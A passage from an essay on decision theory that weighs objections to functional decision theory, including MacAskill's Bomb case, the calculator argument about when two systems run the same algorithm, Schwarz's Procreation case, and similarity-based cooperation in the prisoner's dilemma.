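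Yudkowsky and Soares think people's intuitions about this case are unreliable, and they compare it to a story from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival, and he can detect a lie 99% of the time. Once she is safe, paying gains her nothing, just as leaving the thousand gains her nothing once she has seen the million. If she values her life at $1,000,000, an agent who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who wouldn't pay expects to lose $990,000. Many people think she should pay the driver but take both boxes, though the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the driver's case has a moral side, since refusing to pay betrays someone who saved her life. That seems enough to explain why people react differently to the two cases, so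 the comparison doesn't show that people who favor paying the driver must also favor leaving the thousand.

Their argument from information is harder to dismiss. An agent using EDT would pay for a blindfold before the boxes appeared. With it on, she would take only box B. The predictor would expect this, so she would almost certainly be rich. It is odd for a rational agent to pay not to learn something relevant to her choice. An agent who chooses policies never needs the blindfold, because she can always pick a policy that prescribes the same act whatever she sees.

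Causal decision theorists can accept that it is better to be an agent who leaves the thousand and still deny that leaving it is rational. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill proposes using CDT to judge both acts and the kind of person to be. The two judgments can conflict, since it may be best to be someone who would pay Parfit's driver even though paying is the wrong act when the time comes. On this view, an agent who can commit to paying beforehand should do so, but if she hasn't, she should keep her money.

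Everyone in this dispute agrees about what she would have wanted beforehand, but not about whether that gives her a reason to act now. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a 2026 forum post, suggests treating such a reason as something like cooperation with one's past self, and keeping it out of the theory of rational choice. This describes the agent in front of the full box quite well, but it works less well for a copy that aliens built independently, because no earlier commitment of hers could have influenced that copy.

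### Bomb

MacAskill also devised a case meant to show that following the best policy can be absurd. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, then put a bomb in Left if the answer was Right and left the box empty if the answer was Left. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet a predictor again.

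MacAskill reads FDT as implying that she should take Left. If her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. He thinks this breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this rule, an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should take the act with the highest payoff. She can see the bomb, so under the rule she should pay the $100.

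Whether taking Left is the best policy depends on how bad burning to death is. Let D be its cost in dollars. An agent who would take Left even on seeing a bomb almost never sees one, so her policy costs D/10²⁴ on average. An agent who would take Right pays $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy only if D is below 10²⁶ dollars. An agent who dreads burning more than that should take Right under either theory. This isn't much of a defense, though, because for any finite D MacAskill could make the predictor accurate enough for Left to be the better policy.

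Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, accepts that the agent should take Left. He thinks we should judge her by the expected utility of her policy under the probabilities that define the problem, which make it overwhelmingly likely that someone with her policy never meets a bomb. To him, objecting that she burns is like criticizing a bet at excellent odds because it lost. But the agent, unlike a gambler whose dice have landed, can see that she has lost and still escape by paying $100. The two sides disagree about whether she should.

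MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities should have this authority. Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tried both and found she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. Demski replies that she should compare policies. "Eat whichever I turn out to like" does better by her earlier beliefs than "eat avocado regardless", so she eats the hummus. His reply works because an agent who chooses a policy in advance still uses her evidence. The policy departs from ordinary updating only if what she would do in one situation affects how she fares in another, as when somebody predicts her.

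Another reader points out that MacAskill's case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the bomb out. In the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs, the real agent sees the bomb, takes Right and pays $100. She never burns under this policy, and the two theories agree.

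Suppose instead that the simulated agent does see a bomb. Then an agent who sees one can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that she should take Right, because Left will burn her if she is real, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated. UDT doesn't allow this reasoning, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The reader thinks this could be a defect in a theory for human beings, who may well have selfish values.

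The copies with the $600,000 bonus face the same difficulty if they are selfish. Once one of them hears the news, she needs another reason to keep using averages that count both copies' money.

Bomb is also a poor test because it combines a horrible death with a probability too small to imagine, and people judge both badly. One reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left even after seeing the fine costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $99. Taking Left then seems much less absurd, though in the rare cases where the agent sees the fine, she still pays $1,000 to avoid paying $100.

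Another reply uses a case with no rare event. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If she wins, she gets $2, but only if the predictor expects that she would have paid had she lost. If she loses, she can pay $1 or back out. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of backing out is worth nothing. Once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar, so an agent who obeys it never makes money from such bets. Because she loses half the time, it is harder to call the problem unfair to either side.

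An agent could also choose the best policy among those that never violate Guaranteed Payoffs by prescribing an act she can see is worse. She would then take both transparent boxes and pay $100 to avoid the bomb, and Parfit's driver would probably leave her in the desert. But she could still coordinate with a numbered copy and cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when an agent is certain what each act would get her, and she doesn't know what her copy has chosen. Someone who finds it absurd to take the bomb can therefore still think it rational to cooperate with a copy in another room.

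## When two systems run the same procedure

So far, we have assumed that the player in the other room is a copy. An agent who meets a real machine has to work out whether it runs her procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether it does.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compares two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign country and is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. When someone enters 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

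If the sign means the same thing abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and gives the negative of the sum, so it computes a different function. If people there write positive numbers with a dash and negative numbers without one, it computes the same function in another notation. Opening the machine won't show which function it computes, because its circuits are the same however people read the display. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes here, and that the algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

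This is a problem for FDT in particular, because the agent's graph has arrows only to systems that compute her function. Suppose a predictor has simulated her on a machine that uses the foreign notation. On one interpretation, the simulation ran her algorithm, so she should take one box. On the other, it ran a different algorithm whose result merely correlates with her choice, so she should take both. If neither interpretation is the correct one, FDT does not determine what she should do.

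### What the minus sign changes

One reply is that the foreign calculator works out the ordinary calculator's answer and then negates it. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, the displays would have read 7337 and −7337. The two machines may compute different functions, but both displays depend on the same sum. One could equally say that the ordinary calculator works out the foreign calculator's answer and removes the minus sign. This doesn't undermine the reply, because the dependence between the two calculators has no direction.

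Given this reply, the predictor's notation no longer matters. The simulation returned either the agent's own output in a different notation or the opposite output, which the predictor knows to reverse. In both cases, a different output from the agent's function would have led to a different prediction, so she takes one box.

The same goes for the twins. Suppose the agent's machine stores "cooperate" as 1 and her copy's machine stores it as 0. The payoffs still depend only on which levers the machines pull. If the wires in the other room are crossed, so that the copy defects exactly when she cooperates, she gets nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. She should defect, whether we say the copy runs her function with crossed wires or runs the opposite function.

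But MacAskill has a stronger version of the argument. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states, and one process may map onto many algorithms at once. Suppose part of the US economy happened to map onto the agent's algorithm. To imagine the algorithm giving a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and the change in the economy could matter far more to her than the money in the game.

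Such mappings are easy to construct if nothing restricts them. Someone could list the states that an economy passed through last week, list the steps of the agent's program, and pair them off in order. But they would already have to know every step of the program, and they couldn't use the pairing to work out what the economy would have done with a different input.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog took up MacAskill's argument in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which appeared on two forums on June 29, 2026. A reader replied that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation rules out pairings of this kind. On that account, a system's parts must correspond to the parts of the computation, and the system would have to go through the right steps even if it had started in a different state. The reader thought that the two calculators would then run one algorithm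 with different labels. An economy could hardly meet this standard without containing something close to a working simulation of the agent's mind, in which case it would be less strange for her to treat the economy as a copy.

Demski made two other replies under MacAskill's essay. First, decision theory isn't the only field that needs facts about computation, since anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs, and not on what the brain is made of, needs them too. Second, dependence may be relative to the agent's model of the world. Physical facts don't determine which probabilities she should use to represent a decision problem, and Bayesians accept that, so perhaps they can also accept some freedom about which systems she treats as varying with her choice. He admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

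The comparison with probability holds only in part. An agent can bet on whether her copy's act will match her own, and lose money if her probabilities are bad. But everyone in this dispute can agree about how often the acts match. FDT also needs a claim about what the copy would have done if the function had returned something else, and no bet tests that claim directly. Demski suggests that experience might still lead an agent to accept it. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to learn that it controls the other player than that the two run on separate computers with no causal link. He adds that such a robot would have reached FDT's picture by accident and not on principle.

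### Code, mapping or reasoning

Excluding the economy still leaves open how alike two programs must be. One could require the same source code, the same output for every input, or the same reasoning on the problem at hand. These standards disagree about quite ordinary machines:

| | Same source code | Same output for every input | Same reasoning on this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recompiled copy** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
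| **Different program that always agrees** | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| **Copy with one altered line** | No | Only if the line never affects an output | Yes, if this problem never uses the line |

Recompiling a program translates its source code into machine instructions again, perhaps for another kind of computer. The recompiled copy has the same source code but runs different instructions, so even the strictest standard has to specify which of the two must match. It also has to specify what counts as code and what counts as input. Two computers may run the same interpreter, a program that carries out whatever other program is loaded into it. If the loaded program counts as input, a chess program and a tax calculator running on that interpreter have the same code.

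Requiring the same source code is also too strict. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay imagines twins written in two programming languages that are identical except that capital and lowercase letters are swapped. One twin can prove that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does, so she can still work out the other's choice from her own. A standard that treats these twins as running different procedures has the same weakness as CliqueBot, which defects against a copy of itself if the copy has an added comment.

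Requiring the same output for every input comes closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, however it is computed. One program may sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbors and another by splitting it into smaller lists, but both compute the same function. Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT can't identify algorithms by whether they always return the same thing, because FDT is supposed to distinguish shared algorithms from mere correlations. The objection has force when two programs have merely agreed so far. But if they agree on every possible input, their agreement is a mathematical fact and as good a basis for dependence as the alien calculator's agreement with ours.

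Requiring two programs to agree on every input excludes many copies that should count. If somebody alters one line so that a copy opens a chess game differently, the copy computes a different function, though it plays the prisoner's dilemma exactly as before. There is also no general method for deciding whether two arbitrary programs agree on every input. Comparing the programs only on the present input would be too lenient, because a program that always cooperates would match any agent who cooperates today, even though it would still have cooperated if she had defected. The comparison therefore has to cover more than one input but not all of them.

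Comparing how the two systems reason about this problem handles the altered line better. If the line is about chess, neither player uses it here, so both go through the same steps. Soares meant this too when he said that people who otherwise have little in common can share a small decision procedure.

Whether two systems run the same procedure depends on how much detail the description includes. Suppose the agent's program cooperates if the bonus for defecting is at most $500,000, and the altered line in her copy sets the limit at $400,000. With the usual bonus of $1,000, each program checks the bonus against its limit and cooperates. Their procedure is the same if it is described as "compare the bonus with the limit", but not if the description includes the limit's value. A looser description, such as "work out which act is best", would also cover a causal decision theorist, who defects.

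The limits also show why the choice of description matters. The agent supposes that her program returned "defect" for a $1,000 bonus. She could imagine that the comparison, which both programs share, came out differently, in which case her copy defects too. Or she could imagine that her limit, which is on the one line they don't share, was only $500, in which case her copy still cooperates. The amount of code the programs share doesn't determine which of these she should imagine.

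Bentham's Bulldog finds something close to a paradox in a case where the other player is psychologically identical to you until the prisoner's dilemma begins, and then defects. Apparently you should defect too. But if you defect, the two of you are running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. His question is what you in fact have most reason to do, whether or not you know the other player's choice.

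The circle arises only if today's choices determine whether the algorithms are the same. If the other player's choice differs from yours, something else differed first, such as a fault, an input, or a part of the program that the psychological description left out.

A reply posted on July 3, 2026 gives up on defining sameness and tells the agent how to look for it. She starts from the causal answer. She then searches for a relabeling φ that turns her own procedure *f* into some process *g* elsewhere in the world, so that for the inputs that matter,

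φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*))

For the calculators, the relabeling φ keeps the sums the same and reverses the sign of the answers. To test a relabeling, an agent can compare source code, or give both processes many different inputs and try to make them diverge. She weights each relabeling by the probability that it holds, and acts on it only if she expects a better result than from the causal answer. Nobody has found a relabeling that would let her benefit from a match between her mind and the US economy, so she leaves the economy out of her calculation. She also leaves out a gene that makes people take two boxes, because nobody could show that the gene changes with her decision.

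This seems a sensible way to recognize all three machines in the table, including an altered copy whose changed line concerns chess. It helps less with the two limits. Tests would show that both programs cooperate for every bonus up to $400,000, but not what the copy would do if the agent's program defected for $1,000, because the agent's program actually cooperates on that input.

### A father who followed the same theory

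The verdict in Schwarz's Procreation case also depends on how far the class of dependent agents extends. In this case, a man believes that his father followed FDT when deciding whether to have children. As Schwarz reads FDT, an agent should suppose that the theory itself recommends a certain act. If it recommended staying childless, everyone in history who followed it would have stayed childless in that situation, including the man's father.

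Suppose the man values a contented life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and never existing at 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father's choice varies with his own. Staying childless is then worth (1 − *q*) × 100 and having children is worth 60, so he should have children if *q* is above 0.4. The dependence has to be fairly strong, whereas 0.001 was enough for the twins.

Yudkowsky and Soares's equation doesn't obviously put the father in the class. The variable's label includes the agent's beliefs, and the man's father surely believed many things that his son doesn't. Taken literally, the equation gives the father a separate variable, and the man can stay childless. But the same reading also gives a separate variable to a twin who remembers a different breakfast. A defender who wants to include the twin and exclude the father has to explain why differences in belief matter for the father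 but not for the twin.

One possible reason is that the case leads to a regress, as a reader pointed out under Schwarz's post in January 2019. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he believed that his own father had followed FDT, and so on back. Suppose there was a first FDT follower, who knew that his father had followed some other theory. His existence didn't depend on what FDT recommends, so he would have stayed childless, and the family would have ended with him. The reader concluded that no FDT agent can face the problem.

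Schwarz answered that he meant the case to allow for error, so nothing in it is impossible. One ancestor who made a mistake, or who was wrong about his father, is enough to start the family. But the more such mistakes the man allows for, the less sure he can be that his father's choice would have varied with his.

They also disagreed about which agents do better. The reader thought FDT agents do, because following FDT makes them more likely to exist. Schwarz couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. A family of causal reasoners ends with one contented man, while a family that follows FDT continues, but its members are miserable. Whether the FDT family does better depends on whether never being born is a loss to anyone.

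Procreation seems bizarre largely because the man treats his own existence as an open question, and that has little to do with how wide the class is. A variation without that feature is easier to judge. Suppose each member of a family can pay $1,000 to put $1,000,000 in trust for the next, and each cares only about her own money. A woman has to decide before she learns whether her father paid. If his choice varies with hers, paying leaves her $999,000 richer than not paying. This is one side of a twin prisoner's dilemma, with her father as the twin.

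An agent who cooperates with a copy in another room has the same reason to pay, provided her father actually went through her reasoning. EDT would also recommend paying if she thought his choice was a good enough guide to hers. It wouldn't recommend that the man in Procreation have children, because he already knows that he exists. Including one's father in the class therefore isn't absurd in itself, though *q* may be close to zero for most fathers.

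### Near-copies

Fathers are far from exact copies. Bentham's Bulldog considers closer cases: a brother, an almost exact copy, or the next version of the same AI model. He asks whether their algorithms would have returned something else if the agent's had. He thinks this question has no answer, and that FDT therefore gives no guidance whenever the other system isn't an exact simulation. In a footnote he makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, so this part of his argument doesn't apply to exact copies with the same input.

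He considers two ways to extend FDT to near-copies. In the first, the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns a certain act, as under updateless EDT. But suppose a gene makes people two-box and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes would be good news, because it would suggest that she lacks the gene. She would then take one box, which FDT is supposed to forbid in this case.

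She could instead count only what she learns about other algorithms, since genes and lesions aren't algorithms. Bentham's Bulldog answers with another version of the smoking lesion, in which an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The harm now comes through an algorithm, so the agent gives up smoking for no good reason. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores irrelevant likenesses, such as telling the same jokes, but isn't just how often their final decisions match.

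Defenders face harder cases than the lesion checker, since they can point out that it responds to the lesion and not to anything the agent considers. It treats two people with the lesion the same way, even if one reasons her way to smoking and the other reasons her way out of it. Calling something a simulation doesn't guarantee dependence either. One of the essay's readers quotes an example in which a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One predictor looks at the gene, and another runs a simulation that errs in exactly the cases where the gene and the choice don't match. FDT seems to recommend two boxes with the first predictor and one with the second, though their predictions are always the same. The reader replied that FDT recommends two boxes with both, because the simulation's prediction also follows the gene whatever the agent does. If an agent with the gene takes one box,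 the simulation errs by stipulation, so it still predicted two.

### A cut-off or a matter of degree

MacAskill argues that any line between predictors and mere regularities will fall in an implausible place. Suppose some physical condition makes people inclined to take one box and also, through a natural process, puts a million dollars in the box. Under FDT, the agent takes both boxes. Now suppose a person examines the condition, sees that it will lead the agent to take one box, and therefore puts the money in. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing. He then imagines a series of cases in which this person understands less and less of what she is doing. FDT's advice would have to change somewhere in the series, even though neighboring cases hardly differ.

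Defenders don't have to change their advice at that point. Levinstein and Soares's blue-eyed agent takes both boxes even though the predictor has intentions and has looked at the agent's eyes. But in MacAskill's second series of cases, the physical condition gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a simulation of the agent. That series begins with a mere regularity and ends with a copy, so the advice has to change somewhere along it.

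Demski replied that every decision theory has tipping points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse the advice. This is true, but at an ordinary tipping point the two acts are worth almost the same, so the choice hardly matters. With a sharp boundary between copies and non-copies, changing one line of the other player's program could shift the comparison by a million dollars, given the twins' usual payoffs.

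If dependence comes in degrees, the advantage of cooperating shrinks smoothly, without a jump, as the programs become less similar. Let *q* be how strongly the other player's choice depends on the agent's function, from 0 to 1. The advantage reaches zero when *q* falls to the usual threshold of 0.001. An agent who believes in a sharp line but doesn't know where it falls does the same calculation, with *q* as her confidence that the other player is on the dependent side. The two views lead to different choices only when the agent knows both programs thoroughly, because her *q* should then be 0 or 1 if the line is sharp but could still be 0.6 if dependence comes in degrees.

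A value of 0.6 is harder to interpret. Perhaps it means that in 60% of the ways her program could have returned "defect", the other program would have done so too. She then needs to weight those ways, and she can't get the weights by counting lines of code, because a single limit may determine the result. She could use her own probabilities for how her reasoning will turn out, but then she is back to asking what she would learn from her algorithm's output.

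A weak dependence can also matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how the other party uses it. MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Demski adds that a particular Scot may two-box partly because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots read as children. If she supposes that she takes one box instead, perhaps she should suppose that the other readers do too. Say this raises the share of one-boxers among Scots from 70% to 80%. If the predictor fills the box whenever most Scots one-box, it is full either way, and she should take both boxes. If the predictor fills it with a probability equal to that share, her expected winnings from it rise by $100,000, so she should take only that box and give up the $1,000 in the other.

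### Players who are merely similar

The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory of human cooperation on perceived similarity. A player estimates how likely the other is to choose as she does, and cooperates if that estimate is above a threshold determined by the payoffs. Her estimate may be inaccurate and may differ from the other player's.

In one experiment, 215 undergraduates played a single prisoner's dilemma. Fischer varied both the threshold and how similar the other player seemed. The table gives the percentage who cooperated:

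| | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **Threshold 0.80** | 25% | 34% |

Another way of varying similarity raised cooperation from 67% to 80% with the lower threshold and from 40% to 70% with the higher one. Cooperation rose with similarity in every comparison, as the theory predicts. But people may also be kinder to those who resemble them, and they give up less by being kind when defecting is less tempting. Players who cared a little about each other, like the causal agents that Schwarz would build, could produce the same pattern without treating their own choices as evidence.

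*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, defines the role of similarity more exactly. Each player submits a policy, which receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are and chooses an act based only on that number. The number may contain error, and neither player sees the other's code.

A simple case shows how this can support cooperation. Each player's policy is a limit *t*, and the player cooperates if the reported difference is at most *t*. The report is the gap between the two limits plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players submit *t* = 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. If one of them lowers her limit to 0.9, the gap rises to 0.1 and she defects 20% of the time, which gains her $200 on average with the twins' payoffs. But the larger gap also raises the other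 player's report, so he defects 10% of the time, which costs her $100,000 on average. Raising her limit would also make him defect more often, without any gain to her. The same is true for him, so neither player can gain by changing only their own limit.

In this example, she gains the bonus for defecting twice as fast as she loses his cooperation, so the arrangement is stable whenever his cooperation is worth at least twice the bonus to her. Two policies that always defect are also stable.

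The main theorem is more general. Any outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if it gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff. Players who see only one number can therefore reach the same range of outcomes as players who read each other's entire code. In the twin dilemma, each player can guarantee herself $1,000 by defecting, so mutual cooperation easily meets this condition.

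The theorem is less surprising than it sounds because it leaves the choice of measure free, and the measure could be chosen to recreate CliqueBot. Such a measure is 0 if the players submit two agreed policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the other on seeing a 1. The example with the limits is more informative about near-copies, because its measure tolerates small differences and cooperation falls off gradually. Oesterheld and colleagues also trained machine-learning agents that learned to cooperate using such a number.

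These players can cooperate without settling whether they run the same procedure. A causal decision theorist can join them for the same reason that she can submit a FairBot. Near-copies in separate rooms receive no such number, so if one had a slightly different limit, the other would have no way of knowing.
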